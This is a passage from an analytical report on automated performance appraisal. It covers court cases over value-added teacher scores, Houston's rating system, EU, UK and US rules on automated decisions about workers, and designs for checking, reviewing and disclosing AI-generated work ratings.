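In their fourth claim, the teachers said the district required supervisors to bring their classroom observation ratings into line with the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. He dismissed the claim anyway, because the teachers had framed it as unequal treatment and he did not see how aligning the ratings with the scores divided teachers into groups.

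In 2014–15, observation counted for 50 percent of a rating and student performance for 30 percent. If the allegation was true and observers matched their ratings to the computed score, that score would in effect have determined 80 percent of the rating. Anyone who later compared the two measures would also have found that they agreed, and might have taken the agreement as proof that both were valid. Amrein-Beardsley calls this "artificial conflation."

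Smith's ruling let the due process claim go forward, but the two sides settled in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the union's national organization, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. The settlement would still allow dismissals based on a score that teachers could check. The district also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisal, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Education Week reports that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

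So no judge issued a final ruling that Houston's system was unconstitutional. Amrein-Beardsley called the decision precedent-setting in the title of *New Mexico's Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston's Precedent-Setting Ruling*. But a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, who can follow it if its reasoning persuades them.

### From 14 points to 1

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, a suburb of New York City, since 1997. The state gave her 14 points out of 20 for student growth in 2012–13 and 1 point in 2013–14, and the second score put her in the "ineffective" category. The next year she was rated "effective" again. New York did not let teachers appeal their growth scores, so she asked a state court to set aside the 2013–14 score. Justice Roger McDonough did so in *Lederman v. King* (2016).

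Lederman mainly argued that her students did very well. In 2013–14, 61.1 percent of them met the state standard in English and 72.2 percent in mathematics, while the state average was about 31 percent. The state answered that she was confusing achievement with growth. Of 32 student results, 26 were worse than those of similar students elsewhere. The state's point was fair, since a class can score far above average and still learn less than expected that year.

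But the percentages are consistent with a class of only 18 children, and the previous year's with a class of 16. One child had scored near the top of the scale in third grade. The model predicted a score of 399 for the next year, but the child got 64 questions right and two wrong, and scored 377. Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that child. A student who starts near the top has little room to improve, so one or two careless mistakes can make it look as if the teacher had a bad year.

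McDonough gave five reasons for calling her score arbitrary. The model seemed biased against teachers whose students were very strong or very weak. Her class was small and had many strong students. Strong students could not show as much growth on the test as weaker ones. The state had not explained the drop from 14 to 1. The reason he found most telling was that New York fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance, at 7 percent highly effective, 77 percent effective, 9 percent developing and 7 percent ineffective, so the shares would stay the same even if every student in the state improved dramatically.

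The evidence of bias against teachers like Lederman was weaker than McDonough suggested. The state had identified the 100 teachers whose students were most like hers at the start. Of these, 5 were rated highly effective, 80 effective, 12 developing and 3 ineffective. So 15 percent were in the bottom two categories, compared with 16 percent of all teachers. McDonough said the comparison lacked the detail he needed to assess it. The unexplained drop in her score is a more convincing ground for his ruling, because ordinary noise in a class of 18 can cause such a drop.

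The ruling removed a single score. Lederman had also asked McDonough to stop the state from using the model, but he declined to rule on that request because New York had by then suspended the model's use in decisions about teachers' jobs through 2018–19 and created an appeals process.

### Judges who accepted blunt tools

Other teachers lost even though their complaints seemed stronger. Florida law based at least half of a teacher's evaluation on student growth, but the state's model covered only English and mathematics in certain grades. Districts rated many other teachers on their students' results in subjects they did not teach, or on the results of students they had never taught. Seven teachers, whose subjects included art and music, sued.

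Federal appeals judges ruled against the teachers in 2015. In their opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *Cook v. Bennett*, they acknowledged that the scheme had produced some unfair results. But the teachers had conceded that an official could reasonably believe both that an art teacher improves a school as a whole and that the model could detect this. The judges said that using the model could be rational even if it was a poor way to improve teaching. They left the remedy to voters.

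Two older cases from the same region, by contrast, involved irrational uses of tests. In one, a Mississippi district required teachers to reach a minimum score on the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate admissions test that could not predict how well they would teach. In the other, Florida withheld diplomas from students who failed a test that might have covered material nobody had taught them.

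Judges in Tennessee reasoned similarly. *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015) also involved teachers of untested subjects whom the state rated on schoolwide scores. The judge thought that it would be irrational to rate a Tennessee teacher on test scores from Arizona or on whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season, but that schoolwide scores had at least some connection with the teacher's work.

In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), teachers who had missed out on bonuses objected that the state accepted scores at a 68 percent confidence level. The judge reasoned that 68 percent was rational because a civil trial requires only 51 percent certainty. The comparison is shaky, because a confidence level describes how often a method is right over many teachers, while a civil judge decides what is likely in one case. More importantly, the judge found that the teachers had no property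 interest in a bonus, so due process did not protect it.

### New Mexico never proved its case

In New Mexico, student growth counted for up to half of a teacher's rating. Sawchuk (2015) reports in *New Mexico Court Halts Schools' Use of Teacher Evaluation System* that in December 2015 Judge David Thomson barred the state from using the ratings to punish or reward teachers until a court could decide whether the system was fair. He called it a "Beta test" in which teachers bore the burden, and he was alarmed by how much the mix of measures varied between districts. But he wrote that the theory behind value-added appeared to be valid, according to a newspaper story reposted by the blog Big Education Ape (2015).

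The state then had to show that the system was reliable, valid, fair and uniform. The trial was repeatedly postponed, and VAMboozled!'s *New Mexico Lawsuit* (2019) reports that it never happened. In January 2019, on her third day in office, a new governor ordered the removal of the state's test results from teacher evaluations (Associated Press, 2019). By then the injunction had protected teachers for three years, and nobody had proved whether the scores were good or bad.

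In these cases, judges tolerated crude measures but objected when teachers could not check or contest the result. Neither Smith nor Thomson condemned value-added measures in general. Lederman is a partial exception, because McDonough did find fault with the measure. But he was reviewing one score under state administrative law, and the state could not account for it. Officials defending a whole policy in federal court need only a conceivable reason for it. Teachers did better when they asked officials to justify a particular score, or to show them how to check one.

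### Houston adopts a bell curve

Texas took over the Houston district in 2023 and installed Mike Miles as superintendent. Miles had run the Dallas schools while that district designed its rating system. He quickly introduced a new one in Houston, but a judge temporarily blocked it days after the school year began, according to Newsday (2023). Houston Landing described a revised version that added points for how well the whole school met its goals.

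According to Houston ISD's *TES At-a-Glance* (2025), a teacher's rating for 2025–26 is based 45 percent on classroom observation, 35 percent on student results, 15 percent on planning and professionalism, and 5 percent on school goals. (The district's public explanation gives 30 percent for student results, which would make the total only 95.) Certified evaluators visit each teacher at least once a month and score the lesson out of 15.

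The student measures are simpler than EVAAS. One, used for many mathematics and reading teachers, is the share of students who made at least 60 percent of a year's expected growth by midyear. A teacher can work out much of this from her class list. But her points depend on how she ranks against other teachers in her group, which she cannot verify without their results. Points are also awarded in large steps, so a teacher at the 40th percentile gets 6 points, the same as one at the 91st, while one at the 39th gets 4.

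The district then ranks all final ratings and applies a target distribution. For the first two years, the targets are 3 percent unsatisfactory, 37 percent in two "progressing" levels, 40 percent at the first "proficient" level and 20 percent above that. Two in five teachers will therefore fall below proficient, however well the district's teachers perform overall. New York's curve put 16 percent of teachers in its bottom two categories.

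These levels now decide pay. *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained* lists salaries of $70,000 to $101,000 for returning teachers from 2026–27, with at least $80,000 for anyone rated proficient or higher. The district says the target distribution prevents rating inflation, which *The Widget Effect* and later studies found to be a real problem. The 2017 settlement does little to restrain this system because it concerned dismissals based on value-added scores. A New York judge's objection to bell curves is not binding in Texas.

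The old dispute about observers has also returned. An assistant principal told Houston Public Media that district supervisors had ordered school administrators to lower their ratings of teachers because they did not match those of an outside review team. The assistant principal thought the school's ratings were a little higher because its administrators coach the teachers every day, while Miles thinks administrators inflate them. Both may be right. A second opinion is a sensible check on leniency, but it stops being a check once the first observer has to change a rating to match it. Houston also trains evaluators beforehand and requires them to score three videos within two points of the official rating, which can make them more consistent without telling them what to conclude about a particular teacher.

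Texas AFT's *Houston Federation of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute* describes the union's latest court victory, a partial injunction in 2025 against giving out state-funded raises according to performance. The victory did not concern the accuracy of the ratings; the union had argued that the state legislature had promised the raises to teachers regardless of rating.

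### Why most private employees cannot make Houston's argument

The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states and public bodies such as school districts. It doesn't apply to private employers, so an engineer at Amazon or an agent at a private call center has no constitutional right to a hearing. Most private employees in the United States also work "at will," meaning that the employer can end the job at any time for almost any reason, so they would have no property interest to protect even if the Constitution applied. A union contract can protect employees by requiring good cause for dismissal and an independent arbitrator, but few private employees have one.

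Most can sue only under particular laws, chiefly those against discrimination. The best-known recent suits concern hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that job applicants aged 40 and over could jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them, but she did not decide whether it had. The nearest private-sector equivalent of the Houston claim came in January 2026, when applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring-software company. They argued that its scores are like credit reports, so people should be able to see them and correct mistakes.

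A March 2025 complaint is closer to appraisal because it concerns a promotion. The American Civil Liberties Union told civil rights agencies that the software company Intuit had turned down a Deaf employee for promotion after an automated video interview supplied by HireVue. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue said the interview had not used its AI assessment.

Discrimination claims cover only some errors. A Deaf employee can sue if software marks down Deaf employees as a group, but she may have no claim if it confuses her calls with a colleague's and she loses her job as a result. The Houston teachers were complaining about the second kind of mistake.

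### Drivers, loans and a phone contract in Europe

European data protection law covers private companies as well as public ones and gives people rights when a computer makes a significant decision about them. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had shut some drivers out of the app for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. They treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. Ola had to give drivers information about systems that included a fraud score. Both companies claimed trade secrecy, but the judges decided that this did not justify withholding so much from people whose income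 was at stake.

Uber controlled its whole system, but many employers buy scores from a vendor, as Houston did. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that arrangement in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Smith had used similar reasoning in Houston when he refused to believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the district's official measure of effectiveness.

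In February 2025 the same court considered how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges ruled that she could demand an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how a change in her data would have altered the result might be. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

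The Houston and Austrian rulings require different things. Smith wanted teachers to be able to verify the calculation, which would take the data, the code and an expert. The European judges wanted an ordinary person to understand the decision. A clear explanation can help an employee see that the software used the wrong data about her, but it will rarely reveal a bug in the code. Access to the code might reveal the bug, but most employees could not learn from it why they scored badly.

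An AI rating from a language model can be even harder to reproduce than an EVAAS score. An expert would need the same transcript, prompt and model version. Vendors regularly retire old versions, and after that nobody can repeat the test, just as nobody could retest the air traffic controllers' urine. Even the original version may answer differently the second time, as call-scoring models did on about 4 percent of verdicts. But unlike the Houston teachers, an agent who disputes the rating of a phone call can ask a person to listen to the call, provided that the employer has kept the recording and lets her use it.

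## Rules and designs for overseeing automated appraisal

The Houston teachers had to rely on an argument from a case about drug tests because no statute set out a district's duties to the people it scores. Lawmakers, mostly in Europe and California, have since written rules on automated decisions about workers. These rules deal with dismissal and discipline more than with routine monthly scores, and several have not yet taken effect.

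### The main rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | What people must learn | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), since 2018 | Anyone about whom a computer alone makes a significant decision | That the decision is automated, and the logic behind it | On request | A regulator can fine; courts can award compensation |
| EU AI Act, main employer duties from 2 December 2027 | Staff whose employer uses AI to evaluate them | That the employer will use the system, before it starts | Trained overseers with authority to overrule the system | A regulator can fine |
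| EU Platform Work Directive, national laws due by 2 December 2026 | People who work through apps, including the self-employed | What the software monitors, its main criteria and their relative importance | A human must decide on suspension and dismissal | Correction or compensation |
| UK data protection law, as loosened in 2025 | Anyone about whom a computer alone makes a significant decision | That the decision is automated | On request | A regulator can fine; courts can award compensation |
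| California privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Staff of larger for-profit businesses | The purpose of the software, before use, and its logic on request | An appeal to a human, or in some cases a right to opt out | The state privacy agency or attorney general can act |
| California's SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | Employees of private and most public employers | That the employer relied mainly on software, after a dismissal or disciplinary decision | A person must corroborate the result | State officials can act; $500 per violation |
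| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 1 January 2026 | Employees in Illinois | That the employer uses AI in decisions such as promotion or discipline | None required | A discrimination complaint |

### Europe: decisions by computer alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them or the person explicitly agrees.

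In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied this rule to customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customers rated them too low. It permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned 2018 to 2022, so the ruling came years after the suspensions, and the fine does not go to the drivers.

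A company can avoid the restriction by having a person actually make the decision. The Amsterdam judges found Uber's earlier reviews largely symbolic, and the SCHUFA ruling covers a score that the decision-maker relies on heavily. Much ordinary appraisal still falls outside the rule. For example, a supervisor who reads an agent's monthly score, listens to some calls and then sets the agent's bonus has made the decision herself.

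The EU's AI Act regulates the scoring system as well as the decision. It treats AI that evaluates staff, or helps decide on their promotion or dismissal, as high-risk. An amendment postponed the start of the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, which an employer would need in order to check whether its software penalizes an accent.

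*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that not every AI tool used in employment counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not tools that profile people, and rating someone's performance at work is a standard example of profiling. The exemption will therefore rarely help an employer whose software grades staff. Software that only counts AI queries is probably not AI, so the Act would not cover a quota like the Chinese medical-device company's.

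Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission does not apply the ban to software that analyzes only text. A call center in the EU may therefore score the sentiment of a transcript but not the agent's tone of voice. California passed its own ban in September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the law, describes it as barring AI surveillance that recognizes, infers or predicts workers' emotional states.

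### Couriers and drivers

The Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules on contesting a score. A suspended worker can demand written reasons and a human review, and the company must answer within two weeks. The directive also protects reviewers from dismissal or discipline for overruling the software. A reviewer who fears for her job has little reason to tell headquarters that its system is wrong, and few other laws address this problem.

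Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Unions warn that some governments intend to weaken existing labor laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). A directive binds governments, so a courier in a late country generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country passes its own law.

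A human decision protects a worker's income only if it comes before the suspension. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, but an error rate anywhere near that high would justify a human check before suspension.

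### Works councils and unions

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that none of the three EU laws covers every scoring tool in an ordinary job. A system can satisfy data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets. The European Commission hoped to adopt a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026.

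German employees can already influence the targets through works councils, which they elect. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement on general principles of appraisal and before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can ask a court to stop an employer that skips these steps. Most small firms, however, have no council.

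Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to generalize from, but the result is some evidence against the common worry that consultation costs too much.

### Britain

Britain has no law specific to AI, as Pannini and Benassi note. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on automated decisions. Companies can now make most significant decisions entirely by computer if they tell the person, let her respond and provide a human review on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, have stricter limits. A British call center agent whose pay is cut could use these rights only if the loss counts as significant and no manager had a meaningful part in the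 decision. She may not know enough about how the employer set her pay to argue either point.

### California and other states

California legislators passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. A narrower bill, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) covers school districts and defines an automated decision system broadly enough to include statistical models. A California teacher facing dismissal over a value-added score would therefore have a statutory right that the Houston teachers lacked.

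SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it does not stop an employer from setting pay or promotions by software alone. If an employer relies mainly on software for either discipline or dismissal, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer cannot use a result that this person finds inaccurate. But the person may corroborate it using the same data that produced the score. If a transcript wrongly omits the legal notice, a reviewer who reads only the transcript will confirm the mistake. According to a committee analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version required an independent investigation and barred employers from relying mainly on customer ratings.

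Legislators also weakened other protections as the bill advanced. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they dropped workers' right to sue for damages and replaced a copy of the last 12 months of a worker's data with a description of it. The final law does shift the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used software in a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it followed the rules or did not mainly rely on the software. A union contract can waive the whole law if it protects workers from algorithmic management in its own way.

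The state privacy agency's separate rules also cover promotion, pay and work assignments, but only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Employers that meet this standard avoid the rules, which gives them a reason to do the review properly.

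Illinois law deals mainly with discrimination. Employers there may not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on promotion, discipline or discharge, but the ban does not cover a random mistake that affects one person. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated tools used for hiring and promotion, but not of those used for routine appraisal. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI included a right to correct wrong data and appeal to a human. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is a better guide to the state's original aims than to employers' current duties. No federal statute deals specifically with automated appraisal.

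### A checklist from 2015

Most of these laws give people procedures but cover much less about how good a score has to be. In 2015, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) listed eight technical conditions for value-added scores that adapt fairly easily to AI ratings.

| AERA's condition, in short | An equivalent for AI ratings |
|---|---|
| Use only tests that meet professional standards for this purpose | Check that transcripts are accurate for every group of staff |
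| Give separate evidence for each claim based on the scores | Test the system again before a coaching score starts to affect pay |
| Use several years of data and enough students | Use enough calls or documents, from different months |
| Use tests that are comparable over time | Rescore old work after every change of model or prompt |
| Do not score subjects that lack a sound test | Do not score work that leaves no adequate record |
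| Never use the scores alone | The same |
| Keep monitoring the quality and use of the scores | Have people grade a random sample, and look for gaming |
| Report the margin of error | The same |

According to VAMboozled!, the monitoring condition is the district's own responsibility, but Houston paid an estimated $500,000 a year for its scores and audited none of them. Reported margins of error also need to be checked. Rothstein concluded that the Houston model overstated its precision and so too often labeled teachers as different from average.

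The conditions mostly concern measurement and do not specify who can appeal or what to do when people change their work to suit the score. Employers can choose from several designs, but researchers have tested few of them against one another.

### Letting people recompute their scores

An employee who can recalculate her score can find errors such as a missing call or a student who was never in her class. She can do this only if the employer keeps everything that went into the calculation and lets her use it.

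A language model's answers can also vary when it scores the same call again, even if nobody has made a mistake. If 3.8 percent of verdicts change on rescoring, as in the call-scoring study, and a rubric has ten independent questions, about one call in three will get at least one different answer. An employer therefore needs to say in advance how large a difference counts as an error. It could also average several scorings of each call, which makes both the original score and any rescore steadier.

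The main objection is that the easiest scores to check are often the least fair. Teachers could verify a plain average of their students' results in minutes, but it would mostly reflect which students they had. People also can't check their own rankings without their colleagues' data, but measuring them against a fixed standard removes that problem.

### Sending low scores to a person

It is safer to use a score to decide whose work a person should review. An inaccurate system can still be useful for this, provided the reviewer actually examines the work.

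In the earlier example, the software is right 94 percent of the time about whether agents greeted the customer. In 100 calls it reports 10.4 failures on average, of which 5.7 are wrong. A reviewer who listens to every flagged call and is right 95 percent of the time confirms 4.7 failures, and about 6 percent of those are wrong. A busy reviewer who listens to three in ten flagged calls and approves the rest confirms 8.7 failures, and 47 percent of those are wrong. This leaves the agents almost as badly off as they would be without a review, and they will find it harder to complain because a person has signed the result.

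Reviewers have reasons to defer to the software, since agreeing takes a few seconds and disagreeing requires an explanation. Houston teachers alleged that their supervisors had to match ratings to the computed score, and in the Minecraft experiment human managers paid slightly less when they had an AI's advice. An employer can reduce deference by having reviewers grade the work before they see the score. It can also include calls that the software passed, so that reviewers do not assume every case is a failure. If reviewers still almost never overrule the software, someone should check whether it is accurate enough to explain that.

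Human review brings back faults such as favoritism, and reviewing only low scores would miss weak performers whom the formula rated too high.

### Small weights and several measures

In the two-task model, the effort a teacher takes away from untested work is proportional to the bonus, so a smaller weight on test scores does less damage. Adding other measures helps if they cover the neglected work and have different errors.

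The official weight can be misleading, however. Suppose that observation counts for 50 percent of a rating and student results for 30 percent, both on a 100-point scale. Principals give nearly all teachers similar observation scores, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while student results have a standard deviation of 20. After weighting, the standard deviations are 1.5 points for observation and 6 for student results. If the two measures are uncorrelated, student results account for 94 percent of the variance in this part of the rating. Teachers who rely on the official weights would therefore underestimate how much student results affect their rank.

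An employer can first rescale the measures to have the same spread, but this magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences between observation scores. Training observers to use the whole scale is slower but better. Too many measures can also confuse people about what to improve, which is how Fryer explained the failure of New York's school bonuses.

### Avoiding curves

A forced distribution causes errors that better judgment cannot remove, especially in small groups. Suppose that 10 percent of a company's staff do poor work, and that each team of ten must name exactly one poor performer. If poor performers are spread at random, 35 percent of teams have none and must name someone who does adequate work. Another 26 percent have two or more and can name only one. Even managers with perfect judgment would therefore be wrong about 35 percent of the people they name. If groups of 200 each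 had to name 20 people instead, that figure would fall below 10 percent.

The evidence does not show that curves always do harm. Dallas used target shares while its scores were rising, though it also changed much else. But dropping a curve does not fix the leniency it was meant to correct. Training evaluators on shared videos, as Houston now does, addresses leniency directly. So does showing each manager how her ratings compare with other managers', as long as nobody orders her to change them.

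### Checking against a measure that does not count

A call center could adapt the schools' audit tests by having people grade a random sample of calls and not using the results to set anyone's pay.

Suppose the software's average score has risen by 4 points since scores began to affect bonuses. If call scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, hand-grading 140 calls from before the change and 140 from after would detect a real gain of that size about four times in five. At ten minutes a call, the grading takes about 47 hours for the whole center. The graders should not know which period a call comes from.

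Human graders may also believe an agent who says that the problem is fixed, so it is worth phoning some customers to ask. People may try less hard on a check that does not count, as Jacob suspected of Chicago's state exam. Graders can avoid this by using ordinary calls, where the agent does not know that anyone is checking. If managers start to ask individual agents about the results, those results matter to the agents and the company needs a new check.

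### Changing the target

An employer that finds gaming can change the rule. Halving the Chinese company's query quota, for example, got rid of mostly useless queries.

Frequent changes cause two problems. If a company raises the target whenever staff beat it, staff learn to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers were the classic case, because a factory that exceeded its plan could expect a harder one the next year. Changes also make it hard to compare scores from one year to the next. A company can limit both problems by announcing review dates in advance and promising not to raise a target merely because people met it. It also has to make sure that every branch applies the change, which the Chinese company did not.

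### Feedback without consequences

People have little reason to game a score that only they see, but the feedback programs in India and Boston achieved little. Feedback seems to work best when it arrives quickly and suggests a specific next step, as in Demszky's trials.

Limiting automated scores to coaching also depends on a promise that managers may be tempted to break. Once a company holds a year of coaching scores, somebody deciding on layoffs will want to see them. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a compatible purpose or a new legal basis to reuse personal data, which gives European staff some protection. Elsewhere, the promise is harder to break if the software deletes the scores after a few weeks or never shows them to managers.

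### A trial before the score counts

An employer can run a new system for some months, publish the results and only then attach consequences to its scores. The results could include how well the system agrees with human graders, how its error rates differ between groups of staff and how much scores change from month to month. New Mexico, by contrast, did much of its testing on teachers whose ratings already counted.

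A trial without stakes cannot reveal gaming, because staff have no reason to game the appraisal. An employer could therefore add a second stage that attaches consequences to the appraisal in half of its branches, chosen by lottery, and keep checking all branches against a separate measure that carries no consequences. Staff who face the new rule first may reasonably object, so the stakes should be small and the end date firm.

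### How much to tell staff about the criteria

Publishing the criteria helps staff contest a score but also helps them game it, and laws differ on how much companies must disclose. The Platform Work Directive requires companies to explain the main criteria and their importance in advance, while SB 947 requires only a notice after the decision and, on request, a description of the employee's own data.

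The case for secrecy is strongest when a rubric relies on surface signs. If the software gives points for saying "I understand your frustration," agents will say it on every call once the rule is published. But agents will probably work out the rules anyway. Someone who sees the scores of 600 calls a month can infer many of them, and those with time or clever friends will do it first. Secrecy then gives them an advantage over agents who don't know the rules.

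Secrecy also does not stop people from adapting. They adapt to a guess instead, as the applicants in Goergen and colleagues' studies did.

A better reason for keeping some details of an appraisal secret is that, in Ederer and colleagues' model, uncertainty can stop people from neglecting part of the job. School examiners use this uncertainty when they publish the syllabus but not the questions. An employer could likewise tell staff what good work is and show them the evidence behind their own scores, but not reveal in advance which calls reviewers will check by hand.

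AI ratings complicate this compromise. An employee who has the full prompt can paste a draft report into the same model and revise it until the score stops rising. This helps if the revisions fix errors, but it wastes effort if they only add phrases that raise the score. Before publishing its prompt, an employer can revise a few old reports this way and ask people who know the work whether the higher-scoring versions are better.
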